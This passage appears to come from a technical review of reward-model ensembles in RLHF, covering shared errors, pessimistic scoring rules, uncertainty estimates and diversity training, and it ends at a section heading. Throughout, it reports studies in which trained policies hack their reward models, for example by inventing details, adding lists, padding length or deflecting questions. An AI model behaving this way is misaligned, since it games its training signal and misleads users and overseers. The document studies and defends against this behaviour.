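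Reinforcement learning changes the responses a policy writes. During training on the Reddit summaries, the researchers sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 steps and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell, especially when the penalty for leaving the starting policy was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining seeds. This is direct evidence that disagreement rises under optimisation. The fall may slightly exaggerate the effect of unfamiliar text, though, because a trained policy could write five very similar summaries, which would be hard to rank consistently even if the text were familiar.

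### What the ensembles improved

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should make each mistake harder to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models with single ones. Each picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and the researchers measured how often that pick beat a summary from the policy before optimisation. Averaging five models with different pretraining seeds gave a win rate of 90%, against 87.3% for five that shared a pretraining seed and 85.3% for a single model, so the first ensemble lost about a third less often than the single model.

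The difference was larger in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. Here are the scores that a larger reward model, T5-XXL, gave to the resulting assistant policies:

| Reward used in training | Penalty of 0.05 | Penalty of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five models, same pretraining seed | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 1.75 | 1.22 |

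Halving the penalty let each policy optimise its reward further, and this lowered every policy's score from the larger model. The score fell much less for the policy trained with the ensemble with varied pretraining than for the others.

T5-XXL also supplied the win rates, and it was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was assessing. The researchers therefore repeated some tests with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons. Its ratings also favoured the ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking during reinforcement learning than T5-XXL did. A judge trained on the same preferences can evidently miss some of the errors that a policy exploits.

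### Mistakes that every model rewarded

Even the full ensemble did not prevent some changes in behaviour. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% with the ensemble as the reward, and with three of its five members individually. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and, by one measure, copied twice as much from the original post. On the factual task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes it easier to stay consistent with the source.

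Eisenstein and colleagues report that all members of the ensemble agreed that these changes improved the responses. The comparison data gave the reward models some reason to favour longer summaries, because the summaries raters preferred were slightly longer than those they rejected. But both were much shorter than the summaries the policy went on to write. Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so the data show no overall preference for them, though raters may have liked lists in some replies and disliked them in others. A developer would have been wrong to infer from the ensemble's agreement that the data had settled whether these changes were improvements.

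Earlier work they cite found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two answers but underestimate it far from the training data. An invented example shows how this can happen. Raters compare summaries of 20 to 40 words and tend to choose the longer one, but they would dislike anything over 50 words. Five reward models each fit a straight line to these choices, with slopes between 0.04 and 0.06 points per word. A 40-word summary then scores 0.4 to 0.6 points above a 30-word one, and an 80-word summary scores 1.6 to 2.4 points above a 40-word one. The models' estimates of the second gap vary more, but all five rank the 80-word summary first, even though raters would dislike it.

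A model whose scores peak at 50 words would fit the same comparisons just as well. If such models are included, the models that fit the data disagree on whether 40 or 80 words is better, but an ensemble of five straight lines can't show this disagreement. Real reward models are more flexible than straight lines, but members of an ensemble normally share an architecture, training method and preference dataset, so they are likely to extrapolate many trends in the same way.

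Afrin and Shihab express the problem by splitting each model's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. If these parts are independent, then for J models

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u),

where disagreement means the variance of the models' scores for one response, once the models use a common scale. With five models whose errors each have a variance of 2, the results are:

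| Shared variance | Individual variance | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The ensemble is least accurate when its members agree completely. Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by every model can never be detected from the scores alone. If every model overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as if the response were two points better and the models did not share this error. Detecting the error takes outside information, such as a new human judgement or an answer that a program can check.

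### Newer models and stronger judges

In the closest recent counterpart, *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used policies and reward models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained two reward models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, with preference pairs from the same pool, giving the Qwen model fewer pairs so that both reached 79.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons. They then trained policies against each reward model and asked the policies 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

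| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave high scores to confident details, and its policies invented them almost every time. The Llama reward model gave high scores to answers that appeared diligent, and its policies typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The reward models' equal accuracy did not reveal this difference. Correct answers became rarer in all four cases, and neither reward model checked facts. Comparing the two would have alerted a developer to the choice between inventing and deflecting,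 but probably not to this shared flaw.

The damage was milder than in the worst runs by Eisenstein and colleagues. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward did not show up in the scores of two stronger reward models, but those scores levelled off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Most tests with larger models use language models as judges, so they are only indirect evidence about fitted reward models. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states in the training questions. The Llama policy trained with this judge refused to name 98% of the other former capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman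 Empire. When forced to answer, it got 94% of the refused questions right.

A majority vote of five judges from different model families hardly helped. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the resulting policies refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. The policies also refused more than their judges would have, with Llama refusing between 62% and 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Even a complete record of a judge's scores on new responses would therefore not have predicted what the policy did, because the policy had generalised from the training verdicts in its own way.

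*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar failure in school mathematics. With several evaluators, the reward rose more smoothly, but late in training it kept rising while the answers became less accurate. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted even when the solution was wrong.

More capable judges make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes seem to overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. The judges averaged 92% accuracy, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors. J judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these three were equivalent to about 1.4. On a larger set of pairs, ten judgements per pair from five weaker open models, each prompted in two ways, were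 equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Retraining a judge with another seed added only 0.11 of an independent judge. Some of the overlap among the strongest judges may come from wrong labels in the test set, which accurate judges would all contradict. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

Some results for ensembles are also more encouraging. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the overestimate of the chosen solutions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when a reward model is close enough to the true reward, improvements under one carry over to the other, which it uses to explain why averaging reward models helps.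 The original pattern largely holds, in that ensembles reduce reward hacking, but only to a limited extent because averaging more models removes their individual errors and leaves any errors they share.

Correcting a shared error can create a new one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length while training a 3-billion-parameter policy. Its responses became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The researchers prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces the error with another, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known.

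The test therefore has to include responses from the policy trained with the reward model. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but inaccurate on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that comparing average scores can hide differences among the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most.

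### Forecasting a change before training

Training a policy against every reward model to see how its behaviour changes would take a lot of compute. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a way to predict some of the changes in advance. They sampled 16 responses from the current policy to each of 200 prompts and scored them with the old reward model and an edited one. For each feature, such as headings or length, they then calculated its covariance with the change in score from the old model to the edited one. A positive covariance predicts that training against the edited model will produce more of that feature than training against the old one.

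To test this, they edited a reward model to score headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources higher or lower. They finalised the forecasts before training, then did 54 training runs from six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The forecasts correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which they were consistent, and explained 82% of the variation in headings, lists and length. A simpler forecast, based on how much the score fell when they deleted each feature, explained 50%. It was especially inaccurate for length, because the edits also changed the rewards of longer responses in ways that deleting a heading did not measure.

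The method also worked with replacement reward models, either Qwen models trained on more data or one based on Llama. It predicted all seven consistent directions and explained 66% of the response. This suggests that a developer with two near-equal reward models could apply the same calculation to the difference between their scores to estimate, before training, whether one would lead to more refusals or more invented details than the other. The study did not test this use directly.

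Such a forecast would miss shared errors, because two reward models that overrate lists equally do not differ in how they score them. It would also give a weak signal for rare behaviour. If two reward models differ by two points on responses that cite a source and agree on all others, the covariance between citing a source and the score difference is 0.5 when half the responses cite one and about 0.02 when 1% do. A behaviour that appears once in a billion responses would almost certainly be absent from a sample of 3,200.

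Forecasts also become less reliable as the policy changes during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the same method to rank six edits by how much they would widen the gap between the reward and the scores of stronger reward models. After 20 to 30 steps, the rank correlation between forecast and result was 0.94. By steps 160 to 200 it was −0.77, so choosing an edit from the early results would have been worse than choosing at random. The order did not reverse for the three replacement models. A developer can repeat the calculation on new samples during training, which matters because in some runs the incentive for a feature had doubled or changed sign.

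### Direct preference optimisation

DPO gives the policy no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still change behaviour in familiar ways. Wang, Du and colleagues examined three series of public models (Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3) with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The share of responses with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points after preference optimisation, then stayed level through a final stage that used checkable rewards.

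DPO relies on a match between rewards and policies that is exact if the policy can assign any set of probabilities to its responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only some reward functions. If the true one is not among them, DPO returns the closest available, weighting each pair by how often raters compared it. The result therefore depends on which pairs raters compare, even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, whereas the similar dependence described earlier arose because raters' choices did not fit any scores.

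Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with values of 1, 2 and 0. The policy starts by producing them equally often and has a single adjustable number θ, which makes their probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Anything that makes A more likely therefore makes B less likely. With τ = 1, the outcome in the two extreme cases is as follows:

| Pairs that raters compare | A | B | C | Average value |
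|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Only A with C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Only A with B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |

When raters compare only A with C, they rightly tend to choose A. DPO then raises A's probability, which lowers B's and leaves the policy worse than before training. With all three pairs in the dataset, DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction if comparisons of A with C are more than about 3.6 times as common as comparisons of each of the other two pairs. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would make B more likely in every case, because it uses the values of the responses the policy writes, regardless of how often raters compared them.

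Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which gives each recorded response an extra adjustable term so that the policy does not have to account for every preference by itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested how often it gave the better response in RewardBench 2 a higher score. AuxDPO improved accuracy by 32% relative to the starting model, and DPO improved it by 14%. The result supports their diagnosis, although the extra terms might help for other reasons.

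With DPO, a developer can still measure disagreement by training several policies and comparing the scores their probabilities imply for the same responses. But runs that differ only in their random seed use the same comparisons in the same proportions, so in the example they would all rank A above B. Weighting the pairs differently in each run could expose the error, because the order of A and B depends on the weights.

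## Lowering rewards where models disagree

A developer who trains several reward models can score each response with all of them and lower its reward when the scores conflict. The policy then gains less from drifting towards responses that only some of the models score highly. Researchers call this pessimism. Plain averaging does not count as pessimism, because a model that badly overrates a response still raises the average.

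### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k that k reward models give to a response:

- Mean: r̄ = (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- Worst case: the lowest of the k scores
- Mean minus a multiple of the variance: r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

The worst-case rule protects the policy as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. Both pessimistic rules need scores on a common scale, because a model that added ten points to every score would never supply the minimum.

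Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels, changing only the random seed. In a harder version of the experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate the disagreement among real raters. The large model then judged the optimised responses.

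With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 candidates, neither pessimistic rule led to reward hacking, but using the mean did when some labels were flipped. All three rules beat single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with some labels flipped.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 and produced a clearly worse policy. With flipped labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the variance rule. This is good evidence that the variance rule keeps the policy among responses on which the models agree, as intended. It is weaker evidence that those responses are good by human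 standards, because the same large model supplied the labels and judged the final responses.

### One formula for all three

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single idea. They describe what is known about a response's reward by a distribution p, such as the scores of an ensemble. They then imagine an adversary who may replace p with a gloomier distribution Q but has to pay for the change. The reward used in training is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

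r̃ = min over Q of ( E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) ) = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the last average is over p. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each score r by e^(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts weight towards the low scores. If β is very large, any change costs too much and r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free and r̃ approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, r̃ is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

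Suppose eight of ten models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2, the variance is 2.56 and the minimum is −2. At β = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the two low-scoring models from 20% to 93%, and the formula gives about −0.46.

| β | Exact formula | Variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

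The choice of rule changes how strongly the policy favors this response over a duller one that all ten models score 1. With τ = 1, training on the mean multiplies the odds of the disputed response over the dull one by 1.2. Training on the exact formula at β = 1 multiplies them by 0.23, and training on the minimum by 0.05. If all ten models had scored the disputed response 2, every rule would have returned 2, whether or not that score was right.

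For any β below 0.4, the variance rule gives this response a reward below −2, lower than any model's score. No reweighting of the ten scores could justify that, as Hahami and colleagues point out. The rule can also lower the reward when one model raises its score. If ten models score a response 2 and one of them then raises its score to 12, the mean rises from 2 to 3, but the variance rises from 0 to 9. With λ = 0.5, the reward falls from 2 to −1.5, while the exact formula at β = 1 rises slightly, to 2.1. An unusually high score may be a sign that the response is unfamiliar, so the fall isn't absurd, but developers should know that the rule does this.

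Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to τ, the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which would leave nothing to tune. At τ = 0.01, this implies λ = 50, far above the λ = 0.1 that Coste and colleagues used in their earlier reinforcement learning experiments. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that a freely chosen λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances, and that β and τ need not be equal. Their argument is theoretical, so we don't yet know whether the exact formula trains better policies than a tuned variance rule.

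The same paper shows that uncertainty alone does not justify caution. If a developer treats e^(r/β) as proportional to the chance that a response is optimal and averages it over p, the effective reward is β · log E[e^(r/β)]. This is never below the mean reward, and is about 1.78 for the disputed response at β = 1. The argument for the pessimistic version is that optimisation tends to find overrated responses.

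### Where the spread comes from

All of these rules need an estimate of how far acceptable models could differ. Training several complete reward models is the most direct way to get one and the most expensive. *RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four cheaper methods:

| Method | How it produces a spread | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads | 20 two-layer heads on one frozen network | Starting from a network already trained as a reward model |
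| Bayesian last layer | A formula for the uncertainty of one linear head | Starting from a network already trained as a reward model |
| Adapters | 8 sets of low-rank changes to the whole network | Starting from a general language model |
| Dropout | 20 random dropout patterns in a policy trained with DPO | Starting from a general language model |

The Bayesian method needs only one model. It gives a response with features z a spread of √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is nearly the same matrix used earlier to determine which pairs a linear reward model settles. Because this calculation uses one response's features instead of the difference between two responses' features, some of the spread can reflect uncertainty about the level of the score, which comparisons cannot determine.

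To compare the methods, the researchers built an interval around each score and called a verdict confident if the two responses' intervals did not overlap. Their main measure rewards confident correct verdicts and penalises confident wrong ones. They used networks of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three training datasets, and tested the methods on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the small heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The size of the network and its previous training mattered more than the method. Heads on a frozen network did much better when the network came from Skywork's reward models, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Bigger networks brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

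*RewardUQ* recommends starting from such a reward-trained network. This is sensible for accuracy, but it makes disputed pairs harder to find, because all the heads inherit what the network learned from the 26 million pairs. *RewardUQ* also doesn't include reinforcement learning. It measures whether the intervals suit a fixed benchmark, but a penalty for disagreement needs the spread to grow when the policy starts to write something new.

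Evidence from ordinary language models suggests that the low-compute methods miss much of the possible disagreement between models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately. The later they separated, the less they disagreed, and the relationship followed a power law. Adapters and other variations on one finished network separate very late, so the researchers expect them to be much less varied than models trained apart from the start.

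They also divide a model's avoidable error into a part revealed by disagreement within an ensemble and a hidden part that remains after pooling its members' predictions. In the Qwen family, their estimates imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the revealed part by about 24% and the hidden part by about 47%. Disagreement would then reveal a growing share of the error as models get larger, which is encouraging for developers who can afford full ensembles. But these estimates are for next-token prediction. A reward model's hidden error includes mistakes that the raters share, and a larger network might learn those mistakes more faithfully.

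*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses one reward model instead of an ensemble, which takes less compute. It trains the model to predict an interval for each response, adjusts the intervals on held-out data so that they contain the target at the intended rate, and uses their width in reinforcement learning. Because the adjustment relies on held-out responses, its guarantee is weakest for the new kinds of response that the policy produces during training.

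### Restraining the policy where variance is high

Banerjee and colleagues, whose ten heads on one shared network appeared earlier, use the variance in another way. They do not subtract it from the reward. They multiply the KL penalty by it, so that training maximises the average of

r̄(x, y) − β · σ²(x, y) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where σ² is the variance of the ten scores. The policy can then move freely where the heads agree and only reluctantly where they don't.

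The variances ranged from about 3 to 14. The heads' scores differed by more than a constant, but the training algorithm uses the variance of the raw scores without aligning them first. If the heads ranked all responses to a prompt identically and their scores differed only by a constant, the algorithm would still penalize the policy heavily and needlessly on that prompt.

Their formula for the best policy, the reference probability times e^(r̄/(βσ²)), rescaled to sum to one, also needs a correction. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy produces two responses equally often, with variances of 1 and 4. If both score 1, the formula gives the more certain response 68% and the less certain one 32%. If both score −1, the shares are reversed, even though subtracting two points from both scores doesn't change which policy maximizes the objective. The correct solution is the reference probability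 times e^((r̄ − μ)/(βσ²) − 1), where the constant μ makes the probabilities sum to one. The more certain response then gets 74% in both cases.

The experiment with the ten heads compared 80 small GPT-2 policies trained in the usual way with 80 trained using the variance-scaled penalty. The penalties were chosen so that both groups moved about equally far from the reference policy, and the results were scored with a larger reward model. The average scores were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.31 and 0.34, but the variance between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that did worse than the reference fell from 29% to 5%. For a developer who will train and release a single policy, this lower risk is a considerable benefit, and it came without a detectable drop in average score.

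Six further experiments used language models to judge how pleasing a text was. Each judge gave a range of plausible scores. Training used a score drawn at random from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true score. The share of policies that did worse than the reference fell in all six experiments, by 5 to 29 percentage points. This setup favours the method because it makes the training scores right on average. The accompanying theorem shows that scaling by variance never raises the risk of doing worse than the reference, but it also assumes that errors are independent and average zero. Earlier evidence that reward models often make the same mistakes gives reason to doubt that assumption.

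### What caution costs

In the example with ten models, the eight that score the response 2 may be right, but the exact formula at β = 1 still ranks it below a bland answer that every model scores 0. Pessimism lowers the reward of any response the models disagree about, good or bad, and they disagree most about unusual responses.

The size of this handicap depends on the ensemble. Suppose, as in the earlier example of overrated responses, that the models' scores for a response vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 if it is familiar and 2 if it is not. With five independent models and normally distributed scores, the minimum is on average 0.6 points below the mean for a familiar response and 2.3 points below it for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar response therefore needs a mean about 1.7 points higher to tie, or 2.8 points higher with twenty models. The number of models thus acts as a setting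 to tune, although Coste and colleagues count the lack of one as an advantage of the worst-case rule.

Small ensembles also measure disagreement badly. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in a variance estimated from k models at √(2/(k − 1)) of the true variance, which is 71% for five models and 47% for ten. If 20% of acceptable models would give a response a low rating, a random sample of five includes none of them about a third of the time, and every rule then treats the response as safe. Coste and colleagues found little improvement beyond four or five models, but they measured average performance, which an occasional missed low rating would hardly affect.

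A developer can penalise unfamiliar responses without measuring whether reward models disagree. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtract its error from the reward to lower those responses' scores. Unlike an ensemble, this penalty can restrain the policy even when every reward model would extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

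They tested the penalty by choosing the best of up to 512 answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct with all 512:

| Basis for choosing | School mathematics | Harder reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 22.1% |

The penalty worked well, but the last row is worrying if the goal is to improve a policy this way. On the harder tasks, the best method picked the answer that looked most typical, without using the reward model. Yu and colleagues trained the penalty on the policy's own answers to school mathematics problems, so "typical" meant close to what the policy already produced. In one of their examples, the penalty moved a wordy wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000. For that kind of problem, a short answer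 in the required format was likely to be correct. For a request for an original poem, preferring typical answers could remove the best candidates.

When rewards are lowered where models disagree, the reference policy therefore determines many of the choices between answers. In the earlier question about a job far from one's family, suppose half the reward models score the answer that stresses independence 1 and the answer that stresses relationships −1, and the other half do the reverse. Every rule in this section gives the two answers equal rewards, so training leaves their relative odds unchanged. A noncommittal answer that all the models score 0 becomes more likely relative to both. With τ = 1, its odds relative to either one rise by a factor of 1.5 under the exact formula at β = 1 and by 2.7 under the minimum.

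Keeping the reference policy's odds is reasonable only if those odds were sensible to begin with. The Qwen policy that Wang, Du and colleagues trained usually invented details about nonexistent things even before any reward model influenced it. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), training a policy conservatively on a fixed dataset can also make reward hacking worse when the policy later learns from its own new responses, even though that training keeps it close to the reference.

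When reward models disagree, a developer can also train the policy to give several kinds of answer. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) draws a reward function at random from a set of plausible ones, has the policy write several responses, and rewards it for the best of them under that function, so the policy benefits from varying its responses. If eight of ten reward models accept only answer A and two accept only answer B, the best policy under this objective with two responses per prompt gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. This suits a user who can choose among several answers. If the user sees only one, a randomly chosen reward model accepts it 68% of the time, compared with 80% if the policy always gave A.

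## Finding disputed cases early and asking people about them

Lowering the reward of a disputed response prevents some mistakes, but it doesn't reveal whether people would like the response. To find that out, a developer has to ask them, preferably before the policy writes such responses in large numbers. One round of questions could go like this:

1. Train several reward models that fit the recorded comparisons about equally well but disagree as much as possible elsewhere.
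2. Search for pairs of responses that these models rank in opposite orders.
3. Ask people to compare those pairs.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, refit the models and repeat with responses from the latest policy.

In the invented dataset where accuracy always came with length, the first step would ideally produce one model that rewards accuracy and one that rewards length. The two models would rank a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one in opposite orders, and about 30 judgments from raters could show which model matches the raters' preferences. With real data, any of these steps can go wrong.

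### Training models to disagree

Changing only the random seed is a poor way to get varied models, because they all tend to learn whatever is easiest. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could learn to recognise the animals or the backgrounds, and both rules would fit the training pictures equally well. One labelled picture of a cow in a desert would show which rule is right, but only if the developer has a model of each kind to choose between.

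Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output heads. It uses labelled training data and unlabelled cases from the setting where the model will be used, and minimises

Σ Lᵢ + λ₁ Σ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ Bᵢ.

Lᵢ is the loss of head i on the labelled data. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled cases, which measures how much knowing one prediction helps to predict the other. Bᵢ is a penalty that stops a head from giving nearly every unlabelled case the same label, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights. Lee, Yao and Finn aim for independent predictions instead of opposite ones because a head that always predicts the opposite of another may be using the same feature. They then ask for labels on the cases where the heads' predictions differ most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

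One test of DivDis used bird photographs altered so that every waterbird in the training data appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ensemble of two independently trained models. Using labels to choose the better of those two models raised the figure only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to classify birds by background. This is the strongest argument for diversity training, since people's answers can't be used to select the right model if the ensemble doesn't contain it.

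Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train their models one after another with a method called D-BAT. The first model learns in the usual way. The second minimises its own loss on the labelled data plus a multiple of

−log( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ),

averaged over the unlabelled cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to "yes". If both say 90%, the penalty is 1.71. If one says 90% and the other 10%, it is 0.20. The table gives the accuracy of the better of the two models when the unlabelled images came from the test setting:

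| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour matched their shape in training | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Cars and trucks, each paired with a particular digit in training | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Everyday objects in a new visual style | 50.4% | 51.1% |

The gains were largest where the researchers had built in a misleading feature, and negligible for the everyday objects.

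### The right unlabelled cases

Both methods need unlabelled cases in which the competing features predict different labels. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds a second feature in a simple setting, but the proof requires combinations that the training data lack, such as a digit in the wrong colour. When they replaced the unlabelled cars and trucks with animals and other objects, D-BAT's accuracy on that task fell from 73.3% to 58.0%. A developer who already had examples of every important contrast would know what to ask without training any models. In practice, samples from a partly trained policy are probably the best substitute for those examples.

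How well these methods work also depends on the mix of unlabelled cases. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data moved away from the mix that suited each method. The example with accuracy and length helps explain why. Suppose half the unlabelled pairs are ordinary and half are contrasts, with the two responses in random order. The accuracy model and the length model agree on the ordinary pairs and disagree on the contrasts, so knowing one model's choice doesn't help predict the other's, as DivDis requires. If every unlabelled pair is a contrast, the models always disagree. Each choice can then be predicted exactly from the other, and DivDis penalises the models as heavily as if they were identical. D-BAT works best in that case, because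 it favours disagreement on every unlabelled pair.

Disagreement also doesn't guarantee that any of the models is right. If the correct answer to two unlabelled cases is "yes" both times, three models that answer yes–no, no–yes and no–no agree on at most half the cases, yet none is more than 50% accurate. Benoit and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of cases n, using 2n − 1 models. In their experiments, using more than two models did not meaningfully improve results, while using the second-best pretrained network instead of the best one lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Diversity training therefore still depends on the network to produce sensible alternatives.

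Some disagreements between reward models will be trivial. Two models could fit the comparisons equally well and disagree about British and American spelling, and asking raters about that would waste money. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a worse failure, which occurs when telling new cases from old ones is easier than learning a second feature. For example, if the new policy's responses were all longer than the recorded ones, a reward model could satisfy the objective by reversing its usual ranking for long responses. Almost every new pair would then be disputed, and the disputes would not help the developer decide what to ask.

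### Applying the idea to reward models

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) applied part of this approach to reward models in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. They put 100 heads on one network and trained them on UltraFeedback. To keep the heads different, they added the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each one, but they did not train the heads to disagree on unlabelled responses. They then used a few labelled comparisons from a new setting to weight each head in proportion to e^(−number of mistakes), so a head with one mistake counts about 20 times as much as a head with four.

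With a 2-billion-parameter network, an equal average of the heads scored 87.1% on RewardBench, slightly below the 88.4% of the reward model they started from. Using ten labelled pairs from each of the benchmark's datasets to set the weights raised the score to 89.7%. The best possible weights, chosen with the test answers, gave 93.1%. The heads therefore differed in useful ways, and ten labelled pairs per dataset achieved a little under half of the possible gain over equal weighting.

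Reweighting is limited to rankings that some mixture of the heads can produce. It raised accuracy on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fine-tuning a reward model on that dataset reached 73.3%. If none of the models predicts people's answers well, a developer should refit them, as in the fourth step, instead of just choosing the best one.

Researchers have also automated the search for disputed responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) looks for responses that one reward model scores highly and on which two reward models disagree strongly. It adds about 1,000 of them to the preference data, each marked as worse than an ordinary response with an above-average score, and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found such responses. The method assumes that a strange response with a disputed score is bad, without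 asking people, so it would also teach the reward model to reject an unusual response that people would have loved. Raters could instead be asked to judge the responses the search finds.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) did put such cases to people, in simulated environments. Its method constructs behaviour that the agent has not yet tried and asks a user to judge it. Each example is chosen to maximise the reward model's uncertainty, to maximise or minimise the predicted reward, or to be as novel as possible. Examples with high predicted reward can expose reward hacking even when the models in an ensemble agree. Agents trained this way performed at least twice as well as the baselines in new environments. For language models too, it seems sensible to ask people about some high-scoring responses whether or not the reward models disagree, since an ensemble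 can't flag errors that all its members share.

### Mixed results for asking about disagreements

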